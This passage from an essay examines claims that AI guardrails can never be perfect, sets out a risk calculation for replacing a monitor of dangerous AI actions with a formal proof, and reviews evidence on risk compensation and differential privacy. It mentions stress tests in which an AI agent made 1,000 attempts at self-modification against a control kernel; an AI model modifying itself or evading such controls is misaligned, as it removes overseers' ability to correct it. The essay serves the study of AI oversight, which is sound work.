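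In Vassilev's proof, T is the statement that every program that outputs a given forbidden prompt x is more than n bits long. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts but only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, so T must be true for some prompts. A program could search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker C accepts a proof of T for some x, and then output that x. The program has to contain the number n, but writing down even a million takes only about 20 bits, so for a large enough n the whole program is shorter than n bits. If it output an x, T would therefore be false for that x, even though C had accepted a proof of it. So if C accepts only true statements, it can never accept a proof of T for any prompt.

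This argument is sound, but Vassilev then concludes that some hostile prompts will evade any policy, which doesn't follow. A guardrail only has to recognise that a prompt is forbidden, without proving anything about the shortest program that outputs it. For example, suppose a policy forbids all prompts that contain the word "bomb". There are infinitely many of them, so the theorem applies, yet a simple filter can block every one. Someone could still ask about explosives in other words, but that would be a gap in the specification, unrelated to unprovable statements.

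The theorem also assumes an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. Vassilev offers a second version for real systems, which can read only a limited amount of text. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete list of the forbidden ones would in principle be a perfect guardrail, but it would be far too long for anyone to write.

As the result spread, people described it in stronger terms. In its June 2026 announcement, NIST quotes Vassilev as saying that there will always be some prompt that "can potentially evade" the defences. Help Net Security's headline, *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, omits "potentially". In *AI guardrails will always fail. NIST just proved it mathematically*, the security company CovertSwarm equates the existence of one successful prompt with constant failure, but a guardrail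 that some prompt can defeat might still stop almost every attack.

Vassilev's practical advice is good and doesn't depend on the theorem. He recommends that red teams search constantly for new attacks, that developers keep updating their guardrails, and that organisations prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. Evidence from experience is enough to support this advice. In one large public competition, for example, attacks on AI agents had a near-perfect success rate.

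ARYA's own kernel also falls under the theorem's definition of guardrails. Vassilev includes programs that run alongside the model and protections for the network and the operating system, and the kernel has a check at the network gate and others in the surrounding software. If the theorem showed that guardrails inside a model must fail, it would show that the kernel must fail too.

Putting a control where the agent can't reach it is still sensible engineering. But the press release doesn't specify what property was verified. It reports that ARYA used its own AI to stress-test the kernel with 6,240 authorisation requests and 1,000 attempts at self-modification. Even if all 1,000 attempts failed, the statistical rule applied earlier to ARIA's world models would support only the claim that attempts of the same kind succeed less than about 0.3% of the time.

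Another impossibility theorem has clearer limits. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI and must block any that would open a safe. One program searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe only if it finds one. This program is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, which the paper lists as an open problem, is true. Under the theorem, no rulebook based on checkable evidence can approve all the safe programs and none of the unsafe ones.

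The gatekeeper can still keep the safe closed by approving only programs with a valid proof, but it will then reject some harmless programs. Pérez-Acle says the theorem doesn't show that gatekeeping is hopeless or that deployed agents are failing. Simulations with 2.2 million random programs suggest that the difficult cases come from adversaries and are atypical.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) has a similar theorem under a more sweeping title. It proves that no automatic guardrail can block every dangerous program without also blocking some safe ones. A guardrail that does block some safe programs can still block every dangerous one. For example, it could block everything, or allow only a short list of programs that people have already shown to be safe.

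### When a proof replaces a monitor

Since no single safeguard is perfect, a company with a new proof has to decide whether to keep the monitor it already uses. Suppose an AI system would take a dangerous action N times a year if nothing stopped it. The monitor misses a share m of these actions. The proof's assumptions fail with chance q, and when they fail it offers no protection. If the two safeguards fail independently, the expected number of harmful actions a year is:

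- N·m with the monitor alone
- N·q with the proof alone
- N·m·q with both

Replacing the monitor with the proof therefore raises the risk whenever q is greater than m. With N = 10, m = 2% and q = 5%, the company would expect one harmful action every two years instead of one every five years. If it kept both, it would expect one every hundred years.

The last figure is too optimistic if the same problem can defeat both safeguards. Suppose the monitor relies on a sensor that the proof assumes to be accurate. The monitor might miss 2% of dangerous actions while the sensor works and half of them when it doesn't. The second column of results in the table covers this case.

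| Safeguards | Harmful actions a year if failures are independent | Harmful actions a year if a bad sensor affects both |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Proof alone | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.01 | 0.25 |

Keeping both safeguards is still safest, but the second now removes only about half of the risk. A company that had tested its monitor only with a working sensor would measure m as 2% and expect the much better result in the first column.

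The company can estimate m by staging dangerous actions and counting how many the monitor catches. It has no comparable test for q, because it can't stage the failure of an assumption nobody has noticed. If the monitor's errors are independent, it lets through a harmful action now and then, whereas a false assumption in the proof may let all ten dangerous actions in a year succeed.

Replacing the monitor with a proof is sometimes justified. A monitor may miss 30% of dangerous actions, while a proof about a small program on a well-understood chip may have a q far below that. A monitor can also cause harm, for instance by making a car brake suddenly for no reason, so keeping both is not always the safest choice.

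The calculation also assumes that the proof doesn't change how people behave. If it encourages them to use the system in riskier ways, N goes up. With independent failures, N would have to increase twentyfold before the monitor and the proof together were worse than the monitor alone had been. With the shared sensor, a 76% increase would be enough.

### How people respond to assurance

Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risks when one feels better protected. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving more dangerously, and that this cancelled out the expected reduction in deaths. In a Munich study, taxi drivers whose cars had anti-lock brakes drove more aggressively than colleagues without them and had about as many accidents.

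Other studies have found little or no risk compensation. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav reported in 2003 that greater use of seat belts in the United States had reduced deaths, and they found no significant sign that drivers had become more careless. Esmaeilikia and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of bicycle helmets in 2019. Eighteen did not support the idea that helmets encourage risky behaviour, three had mixed results, and two, both from the same laboratory, supported it.

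On this evidence, a twentyfold increase in risky behaviour seems very unlikely, but the 76% in the shared-sensor example is harder to rule out. However, drivers and cyclists adjust their behaviour gradually and keep their brakes, while a manager who removes a monitor after reading a certificate loses all of its protection at once.

Studies of differential privacy come closer to the case of a formal guarantee on a label. A differentially private system adds random noise to its results so that they reveal little about any one person. For every possible result, the guarantee is:

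P(result with your data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without your data)

The protection that differential privacy gives depends on a parameter, ε. If ε is 0.1, including your data can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely. If ε is 10, it can make a result up to about 22,000 times as likely, which is almost no protection. A company can truthfully call either system "differentially private".

Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles surveyed 2,424 people for *"I need a better description"* (2021). People cared about the kinds of leaks that differential privacy can prevent, and were more willing to share information when those leaks were less likely. But the descriptions of differential privacy in use shaped their expectations haphazardly, and could mislead them depending on how the system worked. A correct guarantee could therefore persuade people to share data because they believed it protected them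 from something it didn't cover.

Xiong and colleagues (2020) found that people understood differential privacy better when a description explained its implications rather than the technique. *What Are the Chances?* (Nanayakkara et al., 2023) tested ways to explain ε to 963 people. Explanations that gave the odds of a leak worked better than those that left ε out, and people became less willing to share as the protection got weaker. This supports the defenders of formal methods, who say that a stated assumption is better than a hidden one, provided that decision-makers see it in a form they can understand. However, the participants were deciding whether to share data in a survey, and an engineer deciding whether to keep a monitor might respond differently.

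There is no well-known case of anyone dropping an AI safeguard because of a formal claim. The absence of such cases is only weak evidence that this doesn't happen, since few AI systems have had proofs that would tempt anyone to drop a safeguard, and companies seldom publish their reasons for removing an internal check. The VIPER suit shows that a company can lose money by relying on a claim of proof, but VIPER was not an AI system and Charter didn't remove a safeguard.

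Companies have removed safeguards from AI systems without any proof that the systems were safe. After a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber had switched off the car's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, so that the two systems wouldn't interfere with each other. Uber had also reduced the number of people supervising each car from two to one. Volvo later simulated variations of the crash, and in most of them its emergency braking would have prevented the collision.
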